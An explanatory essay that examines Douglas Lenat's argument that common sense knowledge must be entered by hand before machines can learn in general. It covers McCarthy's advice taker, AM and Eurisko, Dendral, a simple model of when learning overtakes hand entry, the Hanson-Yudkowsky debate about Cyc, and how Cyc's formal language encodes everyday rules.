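# Whether common sense must be built by hand before machines can learn in general, and how long it would take

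## The argument for building common sense first

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the term "common sense knowledge" for what nearly every adult knows about everyday things, people and events but rarely says aloud. Computer programs of the twentieth century mostly lacked it. In the 1980s the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat argued that machines learned so slowly because they lacked this knowledge, and that people would have to supply a large store of it, statement by statement, before any machine could learn about the world in general. He thought this would take about ten years.

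On the evidence to 2026, Lenat was right about the importance of knowledge but wrong about where it had to come from. Language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, have learned much everyday knowledge from ordinary text, without anyone entering it by hand first. Researchers still disagree about how reliable that knowledge is. The ten years began in 1984, but in November 1995 Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, still described his project as moving toward the point where machines could take over the work. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), a paper sympathetic to explicit reasoning, concedes that deep learning has since moved to the forefront of research.

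### The basic terms

Lenat's examples of common sense include the fact that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Another is that dividing a lump of peanut butter gives you two smaller lumps of peanut butter, while sawing a table in two does not give you two tables. Encyclopedias and textbooks, even those for children, are unlikely to contain such facts because writers assume readers already know them. Lenat remarked that telling someone such a fact would probably confuse or insult them.

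Readers nevertheless use such facts constantly. Lenat compared "The box is in the pen" with "The pen is in the box". Grammar does not show that the first pen is an enclosure, but anyone who knows the usual sizes of boxes and writing pens sees it at once. In the textbook chapter *Automating Common Sense*, Ernest Davis uses a passage from Beatrix Potter in which Peter does not eat anything, says he would like to go home, and soon drops half the onions. Five-year-olds follow it easily, although according to Davis it draws on ideas of quantity, space, time, physics, goals, plans, needs and communication.

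A knowledge base is a store of explicit statements, called assertions, that a program can look up and reason from. An example is "you have to be awake to eat". An inference engine is the part of the program that derives new statements from them. Given that assertion and the fact that Fred is eating, it concludes that Fred is awake. This conclusion follows with certainty, but others are only plausible explanations. In Davis's example, someone finds no mail in the mailbox and infers that their spouse has come home.

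A general learner can acquire knowledge and skill in almost any subject by one broad method. Most programs that learn are much narrower. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s, for instance, improved the weights it gave to features of a position, a kind of improvement Samuel had anticipated when he wrote it.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its knowledge is stored in numerical weights, so nobody can open it and find the line that states a particular fact. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) stress that an inference engine, by contrast, can display every step of its reasoning and the origin of each piece of knowledge it used. They describe the output of language models as plausible but not necessarily correct.

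### McCarthy's principle

The idea of telling a machine what it needs to know is older than Lenat's project. In *Programs with Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1959), one of the founders of AI, proposed a program called the advice taker, which would solve problems by manipulating sentences in a formal language. The principle behind it is that to learn something, a program "must first be capable of being told it".

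McCarthy reasoned from the limits of learning programs. A good checkers player grasps the principle of the opposition, an abstract idea about who holds the advantage of the move, but Samuel's checkers program could adjust its weights indefinitely without discovering any such idea. McCarthy thought that a machine could find an abstraction only if it had a fairly simple way of representing it. In theory, a machine could try out arbitrary behaviors, in the form of nerve nets or randomly varied programs, but interesting behaviors are extremely rare among these, and a small, sensible change in behavior seldom corresponds to a small change in the net or the program. He compared this to randomly altering a set of blueprints, which would mostly produce parts that did not fit together. One short sentence, however, can express the opposition, and a program that can use that sentence when someone supplies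 it can at least represent the idea.

He proposed to instruct the advice taker mainly through declarative statements about its situation, along with a few about what the user wanted. In his example, a person at a desk at home has to get to the airport. The program was to deduce that the person should walk to the car from premises such as "I am at the desk" and "the desk is at home", and more general ones about walking and driving. Instructing the program would require no more knowledge of its inner workings than instructing a human being does.

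In *Discussion of the Paper*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that if McCarthy meant only that a machine needs a human's knowledge to behave like a human, the remark was hardly important. He thought the hard part was how a machine with countless millions of facts in memory would pick out the few that bear on its problem. McCarthy replied that he had offered the example to help in thinking about kinds of reasoning, and that the conceptual difficulties already arose at that small scale. This was a fair defense of the example, but it did not explain how a machine would pick out the relevant facts.

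McCarthy's principle requires only that a program be able to accept knowledge as statements, not that anyone state everything beforehand. He did plan to tell a program things first and have it learn from experience later, but this was a research plan for one program. Lenat made the stronger claim that people would have to state an enormous amount of knowledge before general learning could start.

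### The argument in four premises

Lenat and his colleagues made the case in several papers, with varying emphasis. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. A learner that knows little learns slowly.
2. People can write the missing knowledge down as statements.
3. There is little enough of it for people to enter at an affordable cost.
4. No other source will supply it sooner.

Therefore, hand entry (people writing assertions one by one in a formal language) comes first, learning by reading comes second, and learning by discovery comes third.

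The first premise rests on the view, held by Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) in *CYC*, that people take in something new by finding something similar that they already know and recording the exceptions. Children's mistakes illustrate this, as when a child asks whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car. The more a learner already knows, the more often it will find a close match, with few exceptions to record. Lenat had come to this view after building AM and Eurisko, two discovery programs whose progress gradually stopped.

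The second and third premises concern the form and the amount of common sense. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, admitted that nobody yet knew how to represent time, space or belief well, and expected to solve these problems as they came up in practice. They also guessed that a knowledge base of under a million frames (structured records of one concept each) would be enough to improve performance significantly.

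The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because slow learning would not justify entering knowledge by hand if there were another way to get it. Lenat dismissed text as a source for two reasons. Writers leave common sense out, so a program cannot pick it up by reading, and a program cannot read properly until it has common sense, as the example of the boxes and pens shows. Learning programs also needed a stock of knowledge to begin from. Each alternative to hand entry therefore required the knowledge it was supposed to supply, and Lenat saw no way around this except to "prime the pump" by hand.

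The circle holds only if a program must understand a sentence before it can learn anything from it. If a program could learn a little from each of a vast number of sentences it did not understand, and build up understanding along the way, it could start reading with no stored knowledge. Lenat wrote in 1995 that statistics and word frequencies do not resolve questions like the one about the pen. That was a reasonable description of the statistical methods of the time, but language models cast more doubt on it than on any other claim in his argument.

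The three stages follow from three rates of learning, which Lenat and Feigenbaum sketched as curves against the amount a system already knows. Hand entry adds knowledge at a roughly constant rate. Learning from language starts far slower and speeds up as the system learns more. The crossover point is the amount of knowledge at which the system starts to learn faster on its own than by hand entry, and from there on it makes sense to let it read. At the frontier of human knowledge, the rates of hand entry and reading both fall to zero because nobody can tell the system anything new, so it can learn more only through its own research.

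The argument also rests on an assumption that the numbered premises leave out. Lenat and Feigenbaum held that the bottleneck was content, meaning what a system knows, and that its architecture, the design by which it learns and reasons, needed no great invention. They thought deduction, induction and analogy were already understood well enough. They put off answering Bar-Hillel's old question of how a system would find the relevant facts. Once a large system was finding analogies only through long searches, its builders could ask what extra knowledge lets people skip most of the search, and enter that too. Lenat and Feigenbaum thus proposed to solve a problem of architecture by adding content. If that does not work, all four premises could be true and the finished system could still fail to learn.

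Lenat and Mary Shepherd began the Cyc project in 1984, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to carry out the hand-entry stage in full. Its staff wrote common sense assertions in a formal language, and an inference engine derived conclusions from them.

A knowledge base can be filled by hand or by an extraction program, which has a limited scope and collects assertions from text without learning in general. Such a program could, for example, search millions of pages for phrases like "birds such as robins" and record that a robin is a kind of bird, without understanding what a bird is. If these programs work well enough, the argument for entering everything by hand loses its fourth premise. The broader thesis, that an explicit store of knowledge must exist before general learning can begin, would be unaffected because it doesn't depend on how the store was filled. Much of the dispute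 over Lenat's argument is easier to follow once one asks whether a critic objects to entering knowledge by hand or to the claim that the store must come first.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

"Common sense must come first" can mean at least three things, and different evidence counts against each.

The strongest version of the argument holds that no general learner could exist without an explicit store of common sense. Children are a counterexample, since they learn without anyone entering assertions into them. Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, in effect granted this by describing two routes to a human-scale stock of knowledge. One was to enter the initial knowledge by hand. The other, which he called the "100% Natural Approach", was to work out all the instincts and predispositions that evolution has built into human beings, put them into a machine with a suitable body,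 and let it bump into walls, learn to talk and go to kindergarten. A defender may answer that infants do not begin with nothing, and Lenat and Feigenbaum themselves said that newborn brains are far from blank, but this shows only that a learner needs inherited structure, which need not be a store of statements.

A more modest reading is a prediction that a store of this kind will come before the first general learner. The evidence refuting it would be historical. Suppose a language model learns unfamiliar subjects from a few pages of explanation, its makers used no knowledge base to build it, and the largest hand-built store is still unfinished when the model appears. Anyone who accepts the model as a general learner must then give up the prediction, even if a hand-built store could eventually have done the same job.

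The claim may instead be only that hand entry is the cheapest way to start. Refuting that requires comparing costs. Suppose one team pays people to enter assertions for a decade, and another reaches the same score on the same everyday questions with an extraction program or a language model. If the second team spent less, counting computers and salaries, hand entry was not the cheapest. The answer can change over time, because computing and digital text have become far cheaper since 1984 and skilled labor has not. Lenat and Feigenbaum allowed for this by calling hand-crafting the fastest way of getting knowledge into a program "in the 80's".

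If the necessity claim is true, the prediction must hold for any general learner that is ever built. The cost claim, even if true, doesn't guarantee the prediction, because a rich company may well build one first by an expensive method.

Lenat himself mostly held the prediction, and with less confidence than his reputation suggests. In 1987 he and Feigenbaum saw overwhelming evidence that difficult tasks require a great deal of specific knowledge, strong evidence that coping with novelty also requires broad knowledge, and only a "moderate basis" for the three-stage program. Lenat wrote in 1995 that he and Shepherd had started out knowing they had little chance of success, and that nobody knew whether Cyc was necessary. By 2023 he was defending a different claim. He and Marcus argued that any trustworthy general AI would have to combine a language model with formal reasoning over explicit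 knowledge. This claim is about what the finished system must contain, and it could be true even if the language model came first.

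## Whether a learner must already know a great deal

Lenat's first premise, that a learner with little knowledge learns slowly, came from about ten years of work on two programs designed to make discoveries on their own. Both started well but then stalled, and he concluded that they had too little knowledge to keep going. There is good evidence that knowledge helps a learner. But the Cyc project also depended on the claim that machines learned slowly because they lacked knowledge, and that their design was already good enough. The evidence for this claim was much weaker, and Lenat's own explanation of why the two programs had worked counts partly against it.

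### AM and Eurisko

Lenat built the first program, AM, in reaction to an earlier one called PUP5. PUP5 wrote programs, but Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that it was bound to write the one program Lenat had built it to write, so nobody learned anything about intelligence from it. AM, his 1976 doctoral project, had no target. Lenat gave it about 100 simple mathematical concepts, many about sets and lists, and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying, and watched what it did with them.

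AM worked from an agenda of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalizing one. Each task had a score for how promising it looked. AM repeatedly took the task with the highest score and ran the heuristics that applied to it. These could fill in examples, identify a pattern, define a new concept or add tasks to the agenda.

AM's best-known discoveries began with the equality of two lists. AM tried pairs of lists and found that hardly any were equal, and one of its heuristics was to loosen a test that almost nothing passes. The definition of equality compared the first items of the two lists, then compared the remainders in the same way. Without the comparison of first items, the definition checks only whether both lists run out together, and so whether they have the same length. AM then looked for a standard form for lists of equal length and replaced every item with the same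 mark. This turned each list into a tally, which gave AM the counting numbers.

From there AM reached addition and multiplication, and from multiplication the divisors of a number. Another heuristic, to look at extreme cases, led it to numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. AM then conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way, and that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. It proved neither conjecture, but based both on regularities it found in examples it had worked out itself.

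After that the discoveries became rarer and less interesting. Lenat at first blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets and lists and which AM could not replace. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes the revised model behind AM's successor, Eurisko. In this model a learner gathers data about a new idea, looks for regularities and exceptions, and forms hypotheses and tests them by experiment. It then makes new definitions that let it state its most useful conjectures more briefly, and these definitions start the cycle again. AM already worked this way. Lenat added that a learner must sometimes draw new heuristics from hindsight and, more rarely, change how it represents the subject. He thought a body of heuristics was enough to guide all of this, including the search for better heuristics.

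Eurisko therefore stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so that one heuristic could modify another. Lenat ran it for several thousand hours of processor time in about half a dozen subjects, including chip design and Traveller, a game of space war in which each player designs a fleet within a budget. In 1981 a fleet designed with Eurisko's help won a national Traveller tournament against human players.

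But Eurisko stalled too. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected the limit to be processor time, and had hoped it would be a need to learn new representations. They concluded instead that the machine needed to contain a massive part of common knowledge before it started. In their view, AM and Eurisko had enough methods but too little knowledge for the methods to work on. They compared the programs to a campfire that goes out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees.

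This was Lenat's second diagnosis. His first was that AM needed a way to make new heuristics, so he built a program that made them, but it stopped anyway. He never tested the second diagnosis by giving the same programs far more knowledge while keeping their methods fixed.

### How much of the success was theirs

If AM and Eurisko stopped even though their methods were sound, a lack of knowledge is a plausible cause. But we can conclude less from their stopping if much of their success came from something other than those methods.

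Lenat contributed to Eurisko's Traveller victory by going through its results between runs, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit and the program about 40 percent. AM and Eurisko also had trouble naming what they found. According to Lenat, both had large blocks of code for naming new concepts, but most of the names merely merged old ones, and the programs often prompted a person for something more evocative. These names matter because a reader who learns that AM reached the primes will think of what mathematicians know about them, whereas AM had only a class of numbers with two divisors and a score for how interesting the class looked.

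Some of AM's success came from its programming language, Lisp, which is built around operations on lists. Lenat and John Seely Brown examined this in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. AM stored its concepts as short Lisp programs and made new concepts by changing these programs slightly. In elementary mathematics, a small change to a short Lisp program often produces another meaningful function. For example, deleting one comparison turned a test of whether two lists were equal into a test of whether they had the same length. McCarthy had warned in 1959 that small, sensible changes in behavior seldom correspond to small changes in a program, but Lisp happened to be an exception for the mathematics that AM started with. Small changes more often produced nonsense as AM moved on to concepts with longer definitions, and as Lenat tried to modify heuristics that took up far more code.

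On this account, AM slowed down because its language no longer suited its subject. Adding a million everyday facts would not have fixed that architectural fault. Eurisko, which had a representation better suited to changing heuristics, got further but eventually slowed down too, so the Lisp explanation does not rule out Lenat's. At least two explanations therefore fit the same history.

The choice of subjects also matters, because AM and Eurisko worked in fields that a computer can simulate completely, such as mathematics and games. A program can multiply as many numbers as it needs to, but a program that proposes an experiment on DNA has to wait for a person to carry it out. Lenat pointed out that a program with a simulator of Newton's physics could at most rediscover Newton's laws, since nothing in the simulation would behave as relativity requires. He was right that a learner outside these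 fields needs information from somewhere else, but it can come from instruments, other people and written text as well as from a store of assertions.

### What knowledge does for a program

Better evidence that knowledge helps came from Dendral, a program with a narrower task. Feigenbaum and others developed it at Stanford from the 1960s, and it worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Lenat and Feigenbaum reported how many possible structures Dendral had to consider for one chemical formula, C20H43N, as each source of knowledge was added.

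| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---:|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Valences (how many bonds an atom can form) | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

A faster machine could in principle have done the same by brute force. Lenat and Feigenbaum remarked that one could either build a computer with 43 million processors, perhaps by 1995, or talk to the chemists who routinely solve such problems and write down what they know. They also argued more generally that the time needed for a difficult search often grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Extra processors divide that time by a constant, whereas knowledge can slow its growth by ruling out whole branches of the search.

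The table is good evidence that knowledge can replace searching. It also shows that the amount of searching saved depends heavily on which knowledge one adds. The first principles of chemistry removed about a sixth of the remaining candidates, while the rules for magnetic resonance removed all but one. Those specialist rules are useful only to someone who has the corresponding measurement, and nothing else in the table is common sense either.

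A second example, from Lenat, concerns knowing why a rule holds. Suppose a program has three rules for chemical spills, which tell it to use lime on sulfuric acid, acetic acid and hydrochloric acid. The lime runs out, and the nearest substitute is lye. A program that replaces "lime" with "lye" in all three rules will get the sulfuric acid rule wrong. Lime and lye both neutralize all three acids, but lime also forms an insoluble compound with sulfuric acid that settles out, and lye does not. A program that stores the reason for each rule can tell which rules still hold with lye. The case is imagined, but it shows convincingly how deeper knowledge lets a system cope with something its builders did not foresee.

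Lenat and Feigenbaum extended these points to learning by arguing that learning is a task like any other, so their Knowledge Principle applies to it. The principle says that competent performance depends mainly on specific knowledge of the task. Taken literally, it implies that a learning program needs specific knowledge about learning, such as which patterns to look for and when to give up on an idea. Lenat had hoped to provide something close to this with heuristics. To conclude that a learner also needs everyday facts about noses and peanut butter, Lenat and Feigenbaum needed their Breadth Hypothesis, which holds that in an unfamiliar situation one falls back on more general knowledge or finds an analogy in a distant field.

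Lenat and Feigenbaum gave an example of what can happen without such breadth. A program for diagnosing skin diseases, given a description of an old car with red patches on its bodywork, might conclude that the car had measles. A little common sense would certainly prevent this mistake, but it is less clear that it would help the program learn medicine faster. They called breadth only a hypothesis because they had less hard evidence for it than for the value of specific knowledge.

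### How soon learning would take over

The three-stage plan also required an estimate of when learning would become faster than hand entry. Lenat and Feigenbaum sketched a steady rate for hand entry and rising rates for reading and discovery, but left the details open. Hand entry might slow down a little, because finding related concepts takes longer in a larger store, or speed up, because people can copy an existing entry and edit it. Discovery might even outpace reading for a while. They thought only building the system would settle these questions.

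A small model makes clear what the forecast depended on. It is an illustration and does not come from Lenat and Feigenbaum, and it lumps reading and discovery together. Let K be the number of assertions in the knowledge base and t the time in years. People enter h assertions a year. The system adds aK a year by itself, so that a is the fraction by which the store would grow each year if everyone stopped typing. Then

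dK/dt = h + aK.

If the store starts empty, the solution is K = (h/a)(e^(at) − 1). The crossover comes when the system adds knowledge as fast as people do, which means aK = h, or K = h/a. Substituting this into the solution gives e^(at) = 2, so the crossover comes after (ln 2)/a years, or about 0.69/a.

If people enter 100,000 assertions a year and a is 0.1, the crossover comes at 1 million assertions, after about 7 years. If a is 0.01, it comes at 10 million, after about 69 years. Both projects employ the same staff and assume that knowledge speeds up learning, but only the first would reach the crossover within the careers of the people who start it.

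In this model, the time to the crossover does not depend on the rate of hand entry. Twice as many people would fill the store twice as fast, but the system would also have to learn twice as fast to match them, so the crossover would come at the same date, with twice as much knowledge in the store. A crossover after ten years, which Lenat planned for, requires an a of about 0.07.

Nobody had measured a. Lenat and Feigenbaum held that every program ever written, including AM and Eurisko, lay so far to the left of their graph that the learning curve there was more or less horizontal. They therefore had no observations from the part where the curve rises. Two years later Lenat said that Eurisko knew about ten thousand things and a six-year-old about a billion. These figures may explain why a program would learn slowly, but they do not show how much faster it would learn with ten times the knowledge.

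According to Lenat, by 1989 each new fact took less and less work to enter into Cyc, because more of the basic concepts it required were already there. The system also helped by guessing at parts of new entries and pointing out gaps. This was encouraging evidence about h, the rate of hand entry, but not about a, on which the date depends. Lenat nevertheless expected the crossover around the end of 1994, and it did not happen by then. Lenat (1995) had very high hopes for reading and learning in the next ten years.

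The model is more favorable to Lenat's plan than his own description of learning was, because it assumes the system learns a little from the first assertion onward. Suppose instead that learning starts only after the store holds a million assertions, and then grows in proportion to the number above a million. At 100,000 assertions a year, the first million takes ten years. If a is 0.1, the system reaches the crossover, at 2 million assertions, after another 7 years or so, about 17 years from the start. In this version a larger staff does help, because it shortens the first ten years, although it doesn't change the next 7. The planner now has to guess both a and the threshold, and an error in either can add decades.

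AM itself fits the simple model badly. It slowed down even as it gained concepts, so learning does not always speed up with knowledge. One way to explain this is the campfire comparison, which assumes a threshold below which learning dies out. Another possibility is that only the right kind of knowledge speeds up learning, and that most of AM's later concepts were of little use for making new ones. In that case, the number of assertions is a poor measure of progress toward the crossover, and a project could pass any threshold it had set and still find that its system did not learn.

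### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

Lenat's lesson from Eurisko came up again in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about how fast AI might advance. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) republished their posts and some of the comments. Yudkowsky thought there was a more than 10 percent chance that a single AI would improve its own design and quickly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent.

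Yudkowsky had called Eurisko possibly the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and said that its builder, Lenat, then started wasting his life on Cyc. Hanson replied that anyone who admired Eurisko so much should consider what Lenat had learned from it. In Hanson's summary, the lesson was that architecture is overrated and that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Too many researchers had started each project from scratch instead of adding to a common store of knowledge. He granted that people had many complaints about Cyc, including its language-like representations and its secrecy, but thought any project of that size would attract complaints. Cyc had by then collected a knowledge base of "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration", and he expected serious AI projects to import it and translate it into whatever form they needed.

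Hanson therefore concluded that if architecture matters less than people think, a sudden leap through better architecture is less likely. He also thought Cyc gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon, since it seemed to hold only a small fraction of common sense after more than twenty years.

The second conclusion assumes not only that content is important, but also that it will keep arriving at about the rate at which people enter it. Hanson expected slow progress because he thought knowledge was the bottleneck. If he was right, finding a way to get knowledge in bulk could make progress fast. His argument about speed therefore depended as much on Lenat's fourth premise, that no other source would supply the knowledge sooner, as on the first.

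Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained hardly any knowledge at all. He argued that its statements would mean nothing to it if one replaced their English names with arbitrary symbols. He also listed abilities he thought Cyc lacked, such as reasoning with probabilities, sensing and acting. He wrote that he would not fear it even with a million programmers and a computer the size of a moon. In another post he compared programs of this kind to a tape recorder playing back human words, and argued that such "fake knowledge" does nothing, even in huge amounts entered at huge expense.

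His best argument was that you can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" in the right order, but you cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. Yet a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson answered that computers already do many things that chimpanzees cannot, so there is no reason to make them match a chimpanzee's abilities first. Nobody knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was a good early goal for AI.

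Hanson's answer is fair as a point about research strategy, but it does not answer the main objection. The chimpanzee example shows that a learner without a suitable architecture cannot take in even a simple fact, however often the fact is repeated, but not that a learner with one needs few facts. A learner may need both a suitable architecture and many facts, and the example does not show which of these machines lacked more in 2008.

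The two men also disagreed about what had stopped Eurisko, though less than it seemed. Yudkowsky thought that it lacked insight, by which he meant abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Calculus, for example, makes a whole range of physics problems much easier. But this is knowledge too, although Yudkowsky thought the machine lacked a few powerful ideas rather than the millions of ordinary facts that Lenat wanted to give it.

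Part of the dispute was about what counts as "content". In a later exchange, Hanson wrote that human babies start with a lot of inborn information about which patterns to expect. Yudkowsky replied that he pictured an AI in much the same way, except that he would build in less. Hanson then explained that by information he meant any content within an architecture that helps it focus its attention well, not facts like the name of the French capital. Lenat and Feigenbaum had stretched the word "knowledge" in a similar way when they wrote that methods of reasoning are just pieces of knowledge. If every useful feature of a design counts as content, nobody can disprove the claim that content was the bottleneck. But the claim then no longer supports the Cyc project in particular, which set out to enter facts and rules, not to find better ways for a brain or a program to direct its attention.

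### What became of the predictions

Hanson expected others to import Cyc's knowledge, but Yudkowsky doubted they would. He said that people writing a new AI program might buy a database of chess games, but they did not buy the knowledge another program had built up. Two programs that each form their own concept of an apple in effect store it in different languages, so he thought it was usually easier to let the new program learn for itself. Hanson thought programs did not share knowledge because the field was still young. He argued that new technologies begin in many forms, such as steam cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and then settle on standards that make sharing easier. He called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence.

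Hanson made a sharper prediction in one of the comments on the original post that the book leaves out. Another commenter had argued that Cyc's statements are knowledge only for a system that can use them, just as a dollar bill has value only where people trade with it. The commenter gave the example of the board game Go. A book of Go problems can help a person become a strong amateur, but no program at the time played that well, even though programmers had all such books at their disposal. Hanson replied that Cyc was more structured than ordinary prose and easier to parse, so machines that could use Cyc should be feasible well before machines that could use human writing.

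In 2008, Cyc's inference engine could already use Cyc's statements, but only to derive conclusions from them. If Hanson meant only this kind of use, his prediction was already true when he made it and of little interest. As a forecast about systems that learn broadly, it failed, because language models learned from enormous amounts of ordinary writing without having to learn from Cyc first.

Hanson retreated somewhat in 2011, after debating Yudkowsky in person. He conceded that Cyc had a lot of content but still did not learn fast. He suggested that it might not have enough yet, or that Lenat might have sought the wrong content or the wrong format. As long as nobody can say how much content would be enough, the first explanation can always be used, so no evidence from Cyc could count against the theory. The second gives up much of the case for Cyc, since the format was supposed to make its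 knowledge easy to use.

Hanson did not give up the larger point. In the 2011 debate he imagined isolating a group of people with somewhat better brains in a forest, and said the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has so much accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky answered that humans outcompete animals that have been around for millions of years longer, and do so because of their architecture. The two examples are compatible, since Hanson's compares people with similar brains and very different amounts of knowledge, while Yudkowsky's compares humans with animals whose brains are too different for them to accumulate such knowledge at all.

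In 2023 a reader scored the debate by whose view would have made later events less surprising. The reader judged that Yudkowsky clearly won on Cyc, and that Hanson won on the importance of computing power and on whether AI systems would settle on common designs and share improvements. The reader found the evidence mixed on the value of accumulated human knowledge. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, which Yudkowsky counted as evidence for his view. Hanson considered it weak evidence because he had always allowed that narrow tools could progress quickly without much accumulated knowledge. Language models supported the value of human knowledge, since their developers train them on a large part of what people have written.

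Other readers disagreed with the scores. One thought Yudkowsky should win on sharing, since developers mostly retrain their systems and throw the old ones away. That reader would also have given Hanson the point on human knowledge outright, because the most useful systems relied so heavily on imitating human experts. Another reader argued that Hanson's admiration for Cyc showed he would not have expected deep learning to work at all. Someone else defended Cyc, arguing that language models only predict words and that slowly building explicit reasoning was still the only path in the right direction. Another reader questioned the scoring itself, because predictions that people still dispute after the event may never have been definite enough to score.

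Whether systems can share knowledge depends largely on what counts as the same knowledge. Developers can adapt a trained network to a new task, and they can sometimes combine two networks by averaging their weights, though averaging generally requires networks with a common starting point. Neither method is much like moving a store of assertions into an unrelated system, as Hanson had expected people to do with Cyc.

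Language models support parts of both positions on the more basic question. They need an enormous amount of human knowledge, which counts against the view that a good design could do without it. But they also needed a design that could learn this knowledge from raw text, and nobody had demonstrated one by 1987. That year, Lenat and Feigenbaum listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the idle wishes of researchers who wanted a simple recipe for intelligence. Yudkowsky was hardly more hopeful in 2008. He granted that copying the brain or simulating evolution would eventually work, but did not say the same of running neural networks on a computer as powerful as the brain.

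## Whether common sense can be written down as statements

Even if a learner needs a great deal of knowledge, people can supply it by hand only if they can write it as statements that a program can use. Cyc's staff wrote such statements for a large number of everyday facts, although they had to change their formal language more than once. Critics doubted that the method could ever cover all of common sense. Their most convincing arguments concerned skills, such as recognizing a sound, and the difficulty of finding the right statement at the right moment.

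### Encoding one rule

One of Lenat's examples is that you can usually see people's noses. The encoding below imitates CycL, Cyc's formal language, but is simplified and uses some invented names.

The first step is to choose terms. `Alice` and `Bob` stand for individuals, and `Person` stands for a collection. The relation `isa` links an individual to a collection it belongs to, and `genls` links a collection to a more general one that contains it.

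```
(isa Alice Person)
(isa Bob Person)
(genls Surgeon Person)
```

A function can refer to a thing without giving it its own name. For example, `(NoseFn Bob)` stands for Bob's nose, so nobody has to name every nose in the world. Lenat described how Cyc could use the same method to refer to liquid nitrogen as the liquid form of nitrogen, without a new term.

Next comes the rule, in which symbols that begin with a question mark are variables.

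```
(implies
  (and (isa ?X Person) (isa ?Y Person) (facing ?X ?Y))
  (canSee ?X (NoseFn ?Y)))
```

The rule covers every pair of people. Given that Alice is facing Bob, the inference engine concludes that she can see his nose. The English sentence omits the condition about facing because listeners supply it themselves. Without that condition, the engine would conclude that Alice can see everyone's nose.

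The rule still has exceptions. Bob may have a scarf over his face, Alice may be blind, or there may be thick fog between them. One could add a condition for each, but someone can always think of another. Researchers call this the qualification problem, and it comes first in a list of obstacles among McCarthy's files, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986). Cyc's way around it is to treat the rule as a default, which holds unless there is a reason against it. A separate rule can supply such a reason:

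```
(implies (covered (NoseFn ?Y))
         (not (canSee ?X (NoseFn ?Y))))
```

When Bob pulls up his scarf, the engine has one argument that Alice can see his nose and another that she cannot. If someone has also entered a statement that the scarf rule takes priority over the general one, the engine withdraws its earlier conclusion that she can. Logicians call this non-monotonic reasoning because a new premise can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary deduction.

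The last step is to give the rule a context. The staff could put rules about seeing in a context that assumes adequate light, instead of adding "if there is enough light" to each one. Lenat's example of a context also assumed that the people in it were sighted, more or less healthy and sane, and not babies. A separate context for total darkness can contain the assertion that you cannot see anything without contradicting the first. To use the nose rule in another context, the system has to add any assumptions that context does not share, such as adequate light, to the rule as explicit conditions. The companion rule, that you cannot see people's hearts, fails in the context of heart surgery.

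### Why the language changed

Cyc began by representing knowledge as frames. Each frame describes a concept using slots that hold values. The frame for France, for example, has a "capital" slot that holds "Paris". Lenat listed five kinds of statement that this format handles badly.

| Kind of statement | Example | Difficulty for a slot |
|---|---|---|
| A relation among three things | Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio | A slot links a concept to one value at a time |
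| Beliefs and wishes | Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to win a prize | The value is a statement with another statement inside it |
| Quantifiers | Every married person married someone | The slot needs a value, but the statement names nobody |
| Statements about statements | An expert entered most of the meningitis rules in 1975 | The subject is a set of rules, not an ordinary concept |
| Explicit context | Drivers need not make eye contact while talking | The slot has no place for the circumstances |

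The staff therefore moved to first-order predicate calculus, the standard logic of statements about "all" and "some", and added extensions for statements about relations themselves. The richer language also saved work. Cyc had entries for about a thousand occupations, which make 499,500 pairs. Many assertions such as "surgeons are rarely masons" were replaced by one general rule that two occupations are largely separate unless one is a kind of the other.

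To gain expressiveness and speed, Lenat gave up completeness, the guarantee that the engine will eventually find every conclusion that follows from its assertions. This was sensible, since nobody has time to wait for every conclusion, but it means that the system may never find a fact that follows from its knowledge base.

Cyc's builders also gave up numerical certainties. At first every assertion had a number for how likely it was. But nobody knows whether the chance of seeing a person's nose and not their heart is 0.99982 or 0.9997, only that it is high. Any two numbers can also be compared, even if one is a guess about noses and the other is someone else's guess about weddings. Builders of earlier systems had ended up adjusting the fourth and fifth decimal places so that one rule would narrowly override another. With dozens of people writing hundreds of thousands of rules, this became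 unmanageable.

Cyc attached numbers to assertions only where people knew the statistics. It treated other assertions as true by default, and the staff could add that one was less likely than another. The engine then collected arguments for and against a conclusion and compared them. This scheme is closer to what people know, but someone has to supply the likelihood comparisons. A million assertions form about 500 billion pairs, so the scheme is practical only if most pairs never conflict. When two rules conflict in a way nobody foresaw, there may be no record of which is more likely.

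Cyc's staff also added contexts later. They had originally stripped assertions of as much context as they could and put them all into one pool. By 1995 Cyc had hundreds of contexts, for situations such as weddings, camping trips and supermarket shopping. It also had several partial theories of time, each in its own context, instead of one general theory. Lenat took the same approach to space, causality and substances, and aimed to cover only the common cases.

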